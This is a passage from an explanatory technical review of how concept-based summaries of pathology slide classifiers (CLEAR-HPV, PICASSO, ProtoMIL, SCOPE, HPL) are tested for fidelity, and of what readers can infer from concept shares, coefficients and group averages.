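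Equal accuracy shows that the summary performs the task as well as CLAM, but not that it explains CLAM. A molecular test for HPV would be more accurate than both, yet its result would not explain CLAM. To do that, the concept shares should at least be enough to predict CLAM's classification of each patient. They should also reflect what CLAM's classifications depend on, which is harder to establish.

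### How far two equally accurate models can disagree

Equal accuracy only loosely limits how often two models agree. With two possible labels and accuracies *p* and *q*, the share of cases on which they agree is between |*p* + *q* − 1| and 1 − |*p* − *q*|. CLAM's accuracy was 0.765 and the attention-weighted summary's was 0.784, so they agreed on between 55% and 98% of the patients. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 65%. The true figure is probably higher, since some tumours are hard for any method to classify, but Qin and colleagues don't report it.

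A summary can agree with the classifier on most patients and still agree poorly on the classifier's mistakes. Suppose CLAM is right on 78 of the 102 patients, the summary is right on 80, and they agree on 82. The 20 disagreements must be 11 patients whom only the summary gets right and 9 whom only CLAM gets right. The summary therefore reproduces 69 of CLAM's 78 correct answers (88%) but only 13 of its 24 errors (54%). For the other 11 errors, a doctor who used the summary to learn why CLAM was wrong would be reading the reasons for a different diagnosis.

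### A recovery score built from averages

Qin and colleagues do try to measure how closely the summary follows CLAM. In each of the ten test groups, they list six performance figures for each method: accuracy, AUC, precision, recall, specificity (the share of HPV-negative patients the method classifies correctly) and F1. They then compute the ordinary straight-line distance *d* between the two lists, and the *recovery score* is

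*s* = 1 / (1 + *d*).

Identical lists give a score of 1. By this measure, both versions of CLEAR-HPV came closest to CLAM.

This formula does not compare the two methods' predictions patient by patient. Suppose a test group has four positive and six negative patients. CLAM misses one positive patient and raises one false alarm, and the summary makes the same two kinds of error on two other patients. Both have an accuracy of 0.8, a precision and recall of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.83. If their AUCs also match, the recovery score is a perfect 1, although the two methods disagree on four of the ten patients.

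The published averages roughly show how the score behaves. The main article doesn't report specificity, so the first column of the table leaves it out and the second uses an estimate calculated from accuracy and recall. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Method | Recovery score, five figures | Recovery score, with estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-HPV, unweighted | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CLEAR-HPV, attention-weighted | 0.94 | 0.92 |
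| Clusters of the encoder's embeddings | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Attention heatmap | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Dirichlet concepts | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| A perfect classifier | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Always answering "positive" | 0.57 | 0.47 |

These values are illustrations, because Qin and colleagues compute the score within each test group. Their own values are probably lower, since differences in opposite directions cancel out in the averages but not within a group.

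A method that diagnosed every patient correctly would score below the attention heatmap, whose accuracy was only 0.538. It makes sense for a measure of fidelity to penalise a summary for being right where CLAM is wrong. But a good measure would also give the heatmap a low score, and the heatmap's 0.69 sounds like a partial success. The score can't fall below 0.29, because two sets of six figures between 0 and 1 are at most √6 ≈ 2.45 apart.

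The score also counts some differences several times, because five of the six figures depend on the threshold and can all change with it. The encoder clusters' recovery score is lower almost entirely because of their threshold, so another threshold would raise it without changing the concepts.

### Completeness

A better-known measure is the *completeness score*, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Their method splits a network into an early part, which produces embeddings, and a late part, which turns them into a prediction. It reduces the embeddings to concept scores, searches for the best function *g* to convert these scores back into embeddings, and feeds the result to the network's late part. The completeness score is

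(accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the full network − chance).

A value of 0 means that the concepts do no better than guessing, and 1 means that they recover all of the network's accuracy. If we put the CLEAR-HPV accuracies into this formula, with chance at 0.5, the attention-weighted summary gets 1.07, the encoder clusters 0.79 and the heatmap 0.14. The heatmap's poor performance is now obvious. (These numbers only borrow the formula, because CLEAR-HPV predicts with a separate rule and not with CLAM's last layer.)

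Using the network's own late layers is an advantage. In CLEAR-HPV, for example, CLAM's last layer could classify the slide embedding rebuilt from the shares and centroids. If this worked, it would show that the shares work inside CLAM's own calculation, whereas the current rule shows only that they work in a new predictor fitted to the patients' HPV status.

However, completeness compares accuracies. A set of concepts can have a completeness of 1 and disagree with the network on many cases, and a perfect classifier would score 1.89 on the HPV data. Completeness would measure fidelity if the network's predictions replaced the true labels. The flexibility of *g* should also be limited, because a very flexible *g* can learn to solve the task itself from any information in the concept scores, even if it is unrelated to the concepts' names.

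### Concept values that contain more than their names

Such extra information is called *leakage*. The problem first became prominent with concept bottleneck models. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) demonstrated it with a model that predicted whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two concepts, whether it was a 4 and whether it was a 5. Both concepts are absent for all other digits, so they don't indicate whether the digit is odd or even. The model still did better than chance on those digits.

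It could do so because the concept values are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A model might give a 9 a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than it gives a 2, and the next layer can learn to use these small differences. A person who reads "probably not a 4, probably not a 5" can't see them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the obvious fixes don't fully solve the problem.

We can measure leakage as how much the concept values reduce our uncertainty about the label when we already know the facts that the concept names describe. Suppose that among slides with exactly 10% basaloid tumour by area, half are HPV-positive. Knowing the basaloid share then leaves one bit of uncertainty about HPV status, as much as a coin toss. If the reported "basaloid" value lets us correctly guess the status of 90% of the positive slides and 90% of the negative ones, only 0.47 bits remain. The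 other 0.53 bits are leakage, because the name "basaloid share" refers only to the tissue area, which is the same on all these slides.

Attention-weighted shares can leak in this way because they depend on how much weight the classifier gives each tile. The earlier slide, with 60 stroma tiles, 30 keratinising tiles and 10 basaloid tiles, has an attention-weighted basaloid share of 0.58. If a second slide has the same tile counts but paler staining, and CLAM therefore gives each basaloid tile only as much weight as a keratinising tile, the basaloid share drops to 10/52, or 0.19. If one hospital's slides are paler and most of its patients are HPV-negative, the basaloid share will predict HPV status partly by identifying the hospital.

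The shares depend on the attention that CLAM learned from the training labels, but not on any labels from the test slides. PACE also uses the classifier's predicted label to compute the shares.

The attention heatmap's AUC of 0.674 is a rough measure of how well the attention pattern predicts the label without any concepts. So attention weights carry some information about the label regardless of what tissue they fall on.

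Leakage probably doesn't explain most of CLEAR-HPV's accuracy, though, because the AUC was no lower with unweighted shares or encoder clusters. Leakage is a greater concern when we compare average profiles. HPV-positive and HPV-negative slides hardly differ in their shares of the encoder clusters and differ modestly in their unweighted shares of CLAM's concepts. They differ clearly only when the concept shares are weighted by attention. Qin and colleagues take this clear difference as evidence for better concepts, but it could also mean that the weighted shares contain more information about CLAM's prediction. We can't tell which explanation is right from the profiles alone.

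CLAM's attention weights belong in a summary meant to explain CLAM, because the model uses them when it classifies a slide. The resulting shares mislead only if someone reads them as facts about the tissue.

### Enough information, but not the classifier's reason

Even if a summary has no leakage and agrees with the classifier on every slide tested, it can still give the wrong reason for the classifier's answer. Such a summary is *sufficient*, meaning that someone who knows the shares can work out what the classifier's answer will be.

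At a hypothetical hospital, every tumour with more than 20% basaloid tissue also contains many lymphocytes, and no other tumour does. A classifier that responds only to lymphocytes would agree perfectly with a summary based only on basaloid tissue. They would disagree on a basaloid tumour with few lymphocytes, but no slide from this hospital shows one.

This confusion is plausible for HPV. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* describes its own HPV classifier, which has both basaloid and lymphocyte-rich features, and cites earlier work in which a model relied on lymphocyte-rich tissue. Inflammatory cells are also one of CLEAR-HPV's ten concepts. When two kinds of tissue tend to occur together, we have to change one and leave the other alone to learn which one the classifier uses, because more slides of the same sort won't reveal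 it.

### Keeping and removing tiles

The simplest change is to delete tiles and run the classifier again. Li and Su (*GCE-MIL*, 2026) define two tests for a set of tiles that supposedly explains a prediction. The set is *sufficient* if the classifier gives nearly the same output from these tiles alone, and *necessary* if the output changes substantially when they are removed. The researcher must choose a tolerance for each test.

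The tests covered nine types of slide classifier on nine datasets. The table gives the average change in performance compared with using the whole slide. "Saliency" ranks tiles by how strongly a small change in each tile would affect the output.

| Tiles in the set | Change when only these remain | Change when these are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random tiles | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Tiles with the most attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
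| Tiles with the highest saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| Tiles selected by GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

Li and Su describe the changes for attention as changes in macro-F1, the F1 averaged over the classes. That can't be right for all nine datasets, because five concern survival, where F1 doesn't apply. The averages presumably mix F1 with the concordance index. Because they measure performance, they have the same weakness as accuracy comparisons, which is that a classifier could change many individual answers while its average stayed the same.

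The tiles with the most attention are not enough by themselves, and the classifier does nearly as well without them. It still uses them when they are present, because in an attention-pooling model they contribute more to the slide embedding than any other tiles. When they are removed, the remaining tiles provide similar evidence. The small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that attention is a poor guide to what the classifier uses.

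Li and Su measured how common such redundant evidence is. They searched breast tissue slides from the BRACS dataset for small sets of tiles that each preserve an attention-pooling classifier's predicted class and lower its probability by at most 0.05. With sets of eight tiles, 73% of the slides had at least two such sets with no tile in common, and 50% had at least three. Random sets of eight tiles almost never met these criteria. So if an explanation shows a doctor eight tiles that are enough for the classifier's prediction, eight different tiles would often have been enough too.

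This is less of a problem for concept proportions, because the two sets may both consist of basaloid tiles and so support the same explanation. Removing all the tiles of a concept at once would deal with redundant evidence within that concept. It wouldn't help if basaloid tumour and lymphocytes were each enough for the prediction, because the classifier could still use whichever remained.

GCE-MIL itself passes both tests, but it does so by changing the classifier. It trains the classifier together with a selector that gives every tile a value between 0 and 1, and penalises the selector if its average value exceeds 5%. It also compares tiles with eight written descriptions, such as "gland formation" or "necrotic tumor cells", and favours selections that cover all of them. If tile *i* matches description *m* with strength *r*ᵢₘ and has selector value *π*ᵢ, the coverage of that description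 is

1 − (1 − *π*₁*r*₁ₘ)(1 − *π*₂*r*₂ₘ) … (1 − *π*ₙ*r*ₙₘ).

Two fully selected tiles that each match with a strength of 0.5 give a coverage of 0.75, and every further tile adds less.

The named descriptions seem to matter less than the limit on the number of tiles. On BRACS, Li and Su added the parts of the method one at a time and measured how far performance fell without the selected tiles. The drop was 0.090 with a plain selector and 0.318 once they added the limit. A step that turns the selector's values into a definite set of tiles raised it to 0.377, and the descriptions raised it to 0.403. That last increase of 0.026 is small compared with the reported spread of about 0.08. The finished model depends on a few tiles because its training pushed it to. That may be a good way to build a classifier, but it doesn't show what a classifier trained in the usual way was using.

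### Switching concepts off inside an embedding

Deleting a tile removes everything on it, so to test a concept that shares its tiles with others, such as lymphocytes scattered among tumour cells, we need to alter part of an embedding. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues do this with PICASSO, a method described in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each embedding as a sum of a few learned patterns. PICASSO learned its patterns from more than 120 million tiles covering 32 types of cancer. It has 40,960 possible concepts, of which at most 30 are active on any one tile.

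Kim and colleagues first checked that rewriting the embeddings loses little information. The rebuilt embeddings kept over 80% of the original variance. They then gave the rebuilt embeddings to several classifiers and compared the predicted probabilities with the original ones case by case. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities, was below 0.01, which is roughly the divergence between predictions of 90% and 85%. Unlike CLEAR-HPV's recovery score, this comparison measures fidelity directly.

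Next they tested a classifier that detects breast cancer metastases in tiles from lymph nodes. They ranked the concepts by importance using *integrated gradients*, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. For 1,000 tiles that the classifier had called tumour, they set the concepts to zero in that order and ran the classifier again. Removing the top five changed the prediction to "normal" for more than 80% of the tiles. The top two were sheets of large tumour cells, and tumour cells mixed with lymphocytes.

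This shows that the classifier's answers depend on these parts of the embedding, which no accuracy figure could show. It leaves some doubt about what those parts are. Five concepts can be a sizeable fraction of the 30 that describe a tile, and an embedding without them may not resemble any real tissue. The classifier may also output "normal" whenever it detects no familiar features. Removing concepts in random order was a control for this, but random concepts may carry much less of the embedding than the top five.

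A second experiment avoids much of this doubt because the researchers knew in advance what the classifier had learned. They trained a tumour classifier on tiles in which tissue folds occurred with normal tissue, then tested it on tiles in which folds occurred with tumour. Its *sensitivity*, the share of tumour tiles it detects, was 0.990 on data with the original bias and 0.612 on the reversed data. Setting PICASSO's five tissue-fold concepts to zero raised the sensitivity on the reversed data to 0.950 without retraining.

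The same experiment shows how little accuracy can tell us about what a classifier relies on. On the biased data, a summary based on the share of tumour cells would have matched the classifier almost perfectly but missed the folds entirely. However, these figures cover only tumour tiles. Removing a cue for "normal" makes the classifier predict "tumour" more often, so false alarms should also be checked.

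Researchers can also strengthen concepts instead of removing them. When Kim and colleagues strengthened ten lymphocyte concepts in the tumour regions of breast cancer slides, a survival model predicted a lower risk for the patients. This shows that the model associates lymphocytes with better survival. The reported statistics need checking, because with 76 patients in each group the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0005, while the preprint gives 4 × 10⁻³¹. The result also describes only the model's predictions, not what would happen to patients.

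### Similar accuracy after removing some of the reasons

Another experiment is almost enough by itself to answer this section's question. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) also use a sparse autoencoder, but they build the classifier on top of it. Their model, ProtoMIL, receives only the tiles' concept values, takes their attention-weighted average and applies a linear classifier. Each concept's contribution to the score is its average value multiplied by a fixed coefficient, so the explanation is part of the calculation.

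The autoencoder could represent up to 2,048 concepts, but only 74 became active across 7.7 million tiles. A pathologist reviewed these 74 and found five that represented artefacts. In the model for detecting prostate cancer, three of the ten concepts that contributed most had no diagnostic meaning. They responded to blurred regions and tissue edges.

Sun and colleagues set the artefacts and other irrelevant concepts to zero and trained the model again.

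| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Lymph node metastases | 0.907 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.913 |

The two prostate models have the same accuracy to three decimal places, although one uses blur and tissue edges and the other can't. Their accuracies alone therefore can't show which model is which. The rise in accuracy for lymph nodes amounts to two or three slides out of about 130 and could easily be due to chance.

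The unchanged accuracy shows that blur isn't needed for the task, but not how much the first model depended on it, because the retrained model may have learned to get the same information from other concepts. To measure that dependence, Sun and colleagues would have had to switch off the concepts without retraining, as Kim and colleagues did with the folds.

### Dividing the score among named concepts

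SCOPE, the method in *Sparse concept attribution*, changes nothing in the classifier or the slide. It divides the classifier's existing score among concepts that already have names. The researchers collected 989 terms, such as "signet ring cell", from the captions of educational pathology videos. A pathology version of CLIP supplies an embedding *c*_k for each term. SCOPE then uses SpLiCE to approximate the classifier's pooled slide embedding with about 25 of these, in positive amounts *u*_k. The classifier is linear with weights *w*, so its score becomes

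score = Σ_k *u*_k (*w*·*c*_k) + *ρ* + *b*,

where *b* is a constant and *ρ* is the contribution of everything that the named concepts failed to capture.

This equation is exact for any choice of concepts, because the remainder *ρ* makes up the difference. Suppose a slide's score is 1.0. One list of terms might divide it into 0.9 for basaloid cells, −0.3 for keratin and 0.4 for the remainder. Another list might assign 0.7 to lymphocytes and leave 0.3. The division depends on which terms are available and how many of them the method is allowed to use, and the researchers can change either without changing the classifier.

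Dropping *ρ* and predicting from the named concepts alone lowered the average AUC over seven tasks only from 0.95 to 0.93. However, the scores shifted enough to change balanced accuracy considerably on some tasks at the usual threshold. The concepts preserve the order of the slides better than they preserve the classifier's decisions, and AUC alone would not show this.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations match what pathologists know. They wrote reference descriptions of 11 kinds of tumour from the medical literature, and a pathologist checked them. A language model compared the generated explanations with these references and gave each explanation an F1 score, which is high only if the explanation is mostly correct and mostly complete. Its scores correlated well with a pathologist's on 47 explanations (*r* = 0.87).

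| Method | Average AUC | Average F1 of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to all 989 terms | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| A few terms per tile | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A few terms per slide (SCOPE) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Terms drawn at random | – | 0.09 |

The model in the first row classifies slides well using concept values, but its explanations are no better than a random selection of terms. For lung cancer type, its AUC was 0.95, yet its explanation of squamous cell carcinoma scored 0. The researchers suggest that many related terms have high values together, so the classifier can predict from irrelevant ones. The choice of CLIP-like model also affected the explanations more than the predictions. Across three models, the average AUC stayed above 0.86, while the F1 of the explanations ranged from 0.22 to 0.50.

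These results are strong evidence that good predictions from concept values don't guarantee a good explanation. But an explanation can also agree with the medical literature without describing how the classifier works. If a classifier relied on tissue folds, a textbook description of the tumour would score well despite being wrong about the classifier, and a faithful explanation would score badly because it mentioned folds. SCOPE's benchmark shows whether a method finds known features of a disease. A test like PICASSO's would be needed to show that the classifier's answer changes with those features.

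### Removing a concept from CLAM

Qin and colleagues report no experiment in which they remove a concept and run the classifier again. For a linear classifier with attention pooling, such as CLAM, the effect follows from a short calculation. Write *t*_k for the score the classifier would give a slide containing only the tiles of concept *k*. The slide's score is then *S* = Σ_k *g*_k *t*_k, where *g*_k is the attention-weighted share. If we delete all the tiles of concept *k*, the remaining attention weights grow until they sum to one again, and the new score is

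*S*′ = (*S* − *g*_k *t*_k) / (1 − *g*_k).

If stroma, keratinising tumour and basaloid tumour have scores of 0, −2 and 3, the slide with shares of 0.12, 0.30 and 0.58 has a weighted average score of 1.14. Without the basaloid tiles, the score falls to −1.43, and the prediction changes because the score is now negative. Without the stroma, it rises slightly, to 1.30, because the stroma's score of 0 was pulling the average towards zero. Calculating these effects requires both the shares and the concept scores *t*_k, which come from the classifier.

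A fair test would compare each removal with the removal of random tiles that hold the same total attention, to separate the effect of losing the concept from the effect of shrinking the slide. It would also check whether the summary predicts how CLAM's output changes. A summary that counts only basaloid tumour as a sign of HPV falls to zero when the basaloid tiles are removed, and correctly predicts the change to "negative". When the inflammatory cells are removed, the same summary predicts that the slide stays positive. If CLAM's output changed to "negative" on many slides after this second removal, the summary would have missed a feature that CLAM uses, however closely the two had agreed on the full slides.

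## What can a reader infer from the concepts in a summary?

Most readers of a summary can't delete tiles and rerun the classifier. They see a list of named concepts and their proportions, such as "58% basaloid tumour". What they can infer from it depends first on how the concepts got their names.

### Typical tiles and random tiles

Qin and colleagues named CLEAR-HPV's concepts from typical examples, the tiles nearest each concept's centroid. Clinicians confirmed names for five of the ten concepts: inflammatory cells, two kinds of stroma, basaloid tumour and keratinising tumour. Qin and colleagues picked these five for their consistent appearance and clear identity, so the other five were presumably harder to name. All ten still count towards a slide's shares, and the prediction rule can mark an unnamed concept as easily as a named one.

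Tiles near the centroid make a mixed concept look purer than it is. Suppose a concept contains 80 basaloid tiles and 20 glandular tiles, and each tile's embedding is a single number, close to 0 if basaloid and close to 5 if glandular. The centroid is the average, about 1, so the basaloid tiles lie about 1 away from it and the glandular tiles about 4 away. The eight nearest tiles are therefore all basaloid, whereas eight random tiles would include at least one glandular tile more than 80% of the time. If the two tissues were equally common, the centroid would fall halfway between them, and the nearest tiles would be the ones that look intermediate, which may be typical of neither tissue.

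The HPL studies used random tiles instead. In the lung study, three pathologists saw 100 tiles per concept, so a tissue that makes up 5% of a concept had a 99% chance of appearing at least once. Liu and colleagues used 32 tiles per concept for colon cancer, which lowers that chance to 81%. Random tiles did reveal mixtures in the lung study, where Claudio Quiros and colleagues report that the concepts rich in lepidic growth also contained many tiles that the pathologists judged to be acinar or papillary.

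A concept's name can also mislead when a tile contains several tissues. Liu and colleagues estimated the percentage of each tissue in an average tile of each concept, and named a concept after one tissue only if it covered at least 70% of that tile. Suppose the tiles of a "tumour" concept are 75% tumour on average, and those of a "stroma" concept are 10% tumour. A slide with shares of 10% "tumour" and 90% "stroma" then contains 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 16.5% tumour, well over the 10% a reader would infer from the names.

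Some concept names include information that nobody could reliably see in the tiles. Qin and colleagues call two of their concepts "HPV-associated basaloid carcinoma" and "HPV-negative keratinizing carcinoma". A clinician can recognise basaloid cells or keratin, but nobody can reliably see the virus on an ordinary slide. The HPV part of each name comes from comparing patient groups, so it isn't separate evidence that the concept is related to HPV.

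### How far pathologists agree

For the mesothelioma atlas, three pathologists described each of the 47 concepts independently, without access to the patients' clinical data. Seyedshahi and colleagues measured their agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*,

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is the share of pairs of raters who chose the same category and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The values ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 for different features, which the usual scale calls fair to moderate. Pathologists reach similar values in several ordinary diagnostic tasks for mesothelioma, so the disagreement may come from the disease as much as from the concepts.

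Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. Suppose the raters agree in 80% of pairs when they choose among three levels of inflammation. If they use each level equally often, chance agreement is 33% and kappa is 0.70. If 80% of their answers are "none or sparse" and the other two levels get 10% each, chance agreement is 66% and kappa drops to 0.41. Most of the mesothelioma concepts did fall into the lowest level of inflammation. Seyedshahi and colleagues add that features with more categories tend to get lower values, and advise readers to look at the majority votes and unanimous answers as well.

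All three pathologists agreed on inflammation and on necrosis (dead tissue) for at least half of the concepts. They agreed less often on whether spindle cells were orderly or disorderly, so a reader can rely more on "spindle cells" than on "disorderly" in the name "disorderly spindle cells". Concepts that occurred in more than 80% of patients, such as collagen and infiltrated fat, were often less pure than the rest, so the tissues that appear on nearly every patient's list tend to have the least definite names.

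Liu and colleagues tested whether a person can tell the concepts apart. A medical researcher saw three rows of five tiles, two rows from one concept and one from another, and had to find the odd row. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Over 50 trials per concept, the researcher succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on the TCGA slides and 88% to 100% on slides from the clinical trial. Mistakes mostly involved concepts with similar tissue. This is good evidence that the concepts look different and that the difference carries over to new hospitals. However, only one person took the test, and that person could easily distinguish even a mixed concept, since both of its rows would contain the same mixture.

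Another way to check concept names is to compare them with annotations made for a different purpose. Pathologists had outlined growth patterns on 70 of the NYU lung slides, and most tumour concepts matched one outlined pattern, but some names didn't fit. The concept "fibrillar stroma" was unusually common in regions outlined as acinar tumour, probably because the outlines also enclosed the stroma between the glands. In such a case, the concept's name may be more accurate than the annotation.

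### What a coefficient on a share describes

A regression on the shares gives every concept a coefficient, and the HPL studies use these to say which tissues raise or lower a patient's risk. For one patient, they divide the prediction among the concepts with *SHAP values*. In a linear model whose inputs we treat as independent, the SHAP value of concept *k* is

*b*_k × (*x*_k − average of *x*_k),

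where *b*_k is the coefficient and *x*_k the patient's log-ratio value. "Disorderly spindle cells" had a coefficient of 0.052 in the mesothelioma regression. If a patient's value is 3 above average, which corresponds to a share about 20 times as large relative to the other tissues, the SHAP value is 0.156, and this concept alone multiplies the predicted death rate by 1.17. The SHAP values of all the concepts add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average one.

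This division is exact, but it describes only the regression. In HPL, the regression makes the prediction, so the SHAP values explain it, but they don't explain why the encoder placed a tile in one concept rather than another. With a base classifier such as CLAM, a regression on the concept shares is a second model, so CLAM could still depend on inflammatory cells even if the regression gave them a coefficient of zero.

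Coefficients also depend on the patients and clearly aren't fixed properties of the tissue. In Liu and colleagues' separate regressions, a larger share of the concept "mucinous tumour stroma" predicted better survival with standard treatment and worse survival with bevacizumab. This reversal may be due to the treatments or to chance.

A concept's coefficient also doesn't have to match what the concept looks like. In the mesothelioma study, nine concepts predicted a non-epithelioid tumour. Three consisted mostly of disorderly spindle cells, as one would expect, but the other six included epithelioid tumour and chest wall muscle. Seyedshahi and colleagues suggest that the epithelioid tissue came from tumours with both cell types, and that tumours with spindle cells may invade the chest wall more often, which would explain why muscle predicted a non-epithelioid tumour.

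If two concepts always rise and fall together, a regression can assign their whole effect to one or divide it between them without changing its predictions. Claudio Quiros and colleagues' survival regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, which favours dividing the effect evenly. Their regression for lung cancer type penalises the absolute values, which tends to keep one concept and set the other's coefficient to zero. A concept may therefore have a coefficient of zero just because another concept supplies the same information.

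The absence of a tissue can contribute as much to a prediction as its presence. For one lung cancer patient whose tumour returned after 37 months, the concepts that contributed most to the high predicted risk were two kinds of solid tumour and the absence of fibrous lung tissue with lymphocytes. That tissue could be absent because of the patient's immune response, or because the slide includes too little of the surrounding lung.

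### When one share changes, the others must change too

Extra stroma lowers the tumour's share even if the amount of tumour stays the same. The table repeats the earlier example, in which a slide gains 1,000 tiles of stroma, and adds the centred log-ratios that HPL's regressions use.

| Tissue | Tiles, first slide | Tiles, second slide | Share, first slide | Share, second slide | Log-ratio, first slide | Log-ratio, second slide |
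|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroma | 600 | 1,600 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.48 |
| Keratinising tumour | 300 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.19 |
| Basaloid tumour | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.96 | −1.29 |

Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that the second patient has half as much tumour. The log-ratios can mislead in the same way. On the second slide, the geometric mean of the shares is (0.80 × 0.15 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.182, so the log-ratio for keratinising tumour is ln(0.15 / 0.182) = −0.19, down from 0.14. Only the difference of 1.10 between the log-ratios for keratinising and basaloid tumour stays the same.

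Because a slide's log-ratios always sum to zero, we can add the same number to every coefficient without changing any prediction. Coefficients of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 for the three tissues give the first slide a score of 0.36, and so do coefficients of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Basaloid tumour appears to lower the risk under the first set and raise it under the second. Both sets fit the data equally well, so the penalty or some other convention in the software determines which one we get.

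The colon study contains a real example of the problem. Patients with more healthy colon tissue on their slides tended to live longer. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the effect of more healthy tissue "while holding the other 46 HPCs constant" (HPCs are HPL's concepts). But if the healthy share grows, the other 46 can't all stay constant. What they can do is shrink in proportion. Suppose healthy colon grows from 10% to 20% of the tissue, so that its ratio to everything else rises from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. The logarithm of the predicted death rate then changes by

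(*b*_k − average coefficient) × ln 2.25.

A concept with a positive coefficient can therefore lower the predicted risk as its share grows, if its coefficient is below the average. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger share of healthy tissue may reflect a smaller tumour. This explanation seems sensible and doesn't require the healthy tissue itself to be protective.

The HPL studies of lung cancer and mesothelioma replace shares of zero with a small value and shrink the other shares by a common factor so that the total remains one. This *multiplicative replacement* keeps the ratios among the tissues that are present. The lung study uses a value of 0.05%, about a third of a tile on an average slide of 760 tiles. If a single tile is assigned to a missing concept, even wrongly, the concept's share becomes 0.13% and the log-ratio rises by about 1, as much as for an increase from 10% to 28%.

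### Group averages and single slides

Qin and colleagues present their concepts mainly by their average shares in HPV-positive and HPV-negative slides. They plot these averages with 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely the study estimated each average, not how much individual slides vary.

Suppose the basaloid share averages 0.40 in 38 positive patients and 0.25 in 64 negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in both groups. The confidence intervals would run from 0.34 to 0.46 and from 0.20 to 0.30, so the averages clearly differ. But if the shares follow a bell curve, a random negative patient would have a larger basaloid share than a random positive one about 30% of the time. The fact that positive slides contain more basaloid tumour on average would therefore be a poor explanation for a positive slide with a share of 0.10.

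These averages group the patients by their true HPV status. Qin and colleagues suggest that the average for positive patients shows which concepts matter most for positive predictions. To describe the predictions, they would have to group the slides by CLAM's prediction, which was wrong for almost a quarter of the patients. They also show one positive and one negative slide in detail and find that the concepts in the high-attention regions match the group averages. This match is expected, because they describe both slides as representative. Slides that CLAM misclassified would better test whether the concepts help a reader understand a single case.

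### The virus behind both the tissue and the survival

Survivors in the head and neck cohort had a larger average share of the basaloid concept. HPV is linked to both basaloid growth and longer survival, so it could produce this whole pattern even if basaloid growth itself did not make a tumour less dangerous.

For example, in an invented cohort of 100 patients, 40 have the virus and 60 do not. Those with the virus have an average basaloid share of 50%, and 32 of them survive. Those without it have an average share of 20%, and 30 survive. Within each group, survivors and non-survivors have the same average share. Across the whole cohort, however, the 62 survivors average (32 × 50% + 30 × 20%) / 62 = 35% basaloid tumour, and the 38 patients who died average (8 × 50% + 30 × 20%) / 38 = 26%. This difference of nine percentage points arises only because 32 of the 62 survivors had the virus, compared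 with 8 of the 38 patients who died.

Qin and colleagues call the association between basaloid growth and better survival consistent with the known survival advantage of HPV-driven tumours. They don't claim that basaloid growth improves survival, and the data don't support that claim. Even among patients with the same HPV status, other differences, such as tumour stage or treatment, could explain the association.

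A randomised trial can support stronger conclusions, but only if the analysis uses the randomisation. Liu and colleagues found that among patients who received bevacizumab, a larger share of a concept dominated by necrosis was associated with longer survival. Since dying tissue can stimulate the protein that bevacizumab blocks, they suggest that patients with more necrosis may have benefited from the drug. However, another concept with dead tumour and necrosis also predicted longer survival among patients on standard treatment without bevacizumab. Testing their idea would require comparing the two treatments separately among patients with a lot of necrosis and those with little. The trial's data would allow this comparison because it assigned treatments at random.

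### Which questions the shares can answer

The table assumes unweighted shares and names based on random tiles.

| Question | Can the shares answer it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is this tissue made of? | Yes, approximately | Every tile covers the same area, but a tile can contain several tissues |
| Do two groups of patients have different mixtures? | Yes | Averages suit this question, and ratios between tissues protect it from extra background |
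| Which tissues deserve a closer look? | Yes | An association is enough to justify a new study |
| Do folds, blur or other artefacts matter? | Sometimes | They may form a concept of their own, if nobody has removed their tiles |
| Where are the immune cells? | No | Moving the tiles around leaves the shares unchanged |
| How aggressive do the tumour cells look? | Only if the grades have separate concepts | All tiles of a concept count alike |
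| Why did the classifier call this slide positive? | No | The answer also depends on how the classifier scores each concept |

The mesothelioma study produced a hypothesis that pathologists could follow up directly. Among patients with an epithelioid diagnosis, those with more "transitional" tumour, whose appearance lies between the epithelioid and spindle-cell types, tended to die sooner. Pathologists find transitional tumour hard to identify by eye. The shares don't show where it is, but the software has stored the concept of every tile, so it can colour the slide by concept and show a pathologist where to look. The pathologist can then examine those regions at full magnification, with further stains if necessary, to check whether they are transitional tumour.

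Concepts can represent artefacts as well as tissue. Even after Claudio Quiros and colleagues had removed artefact tiles from the lung data, one of the 46 remaining concepts contained tissue folds and another had tiles with large empty areas at the edge of the tissue. If such a concept is more common in one group of patients, the groups may differ in how laboratories prepared their slides, and a classifier could learn that difference instead of the disease.

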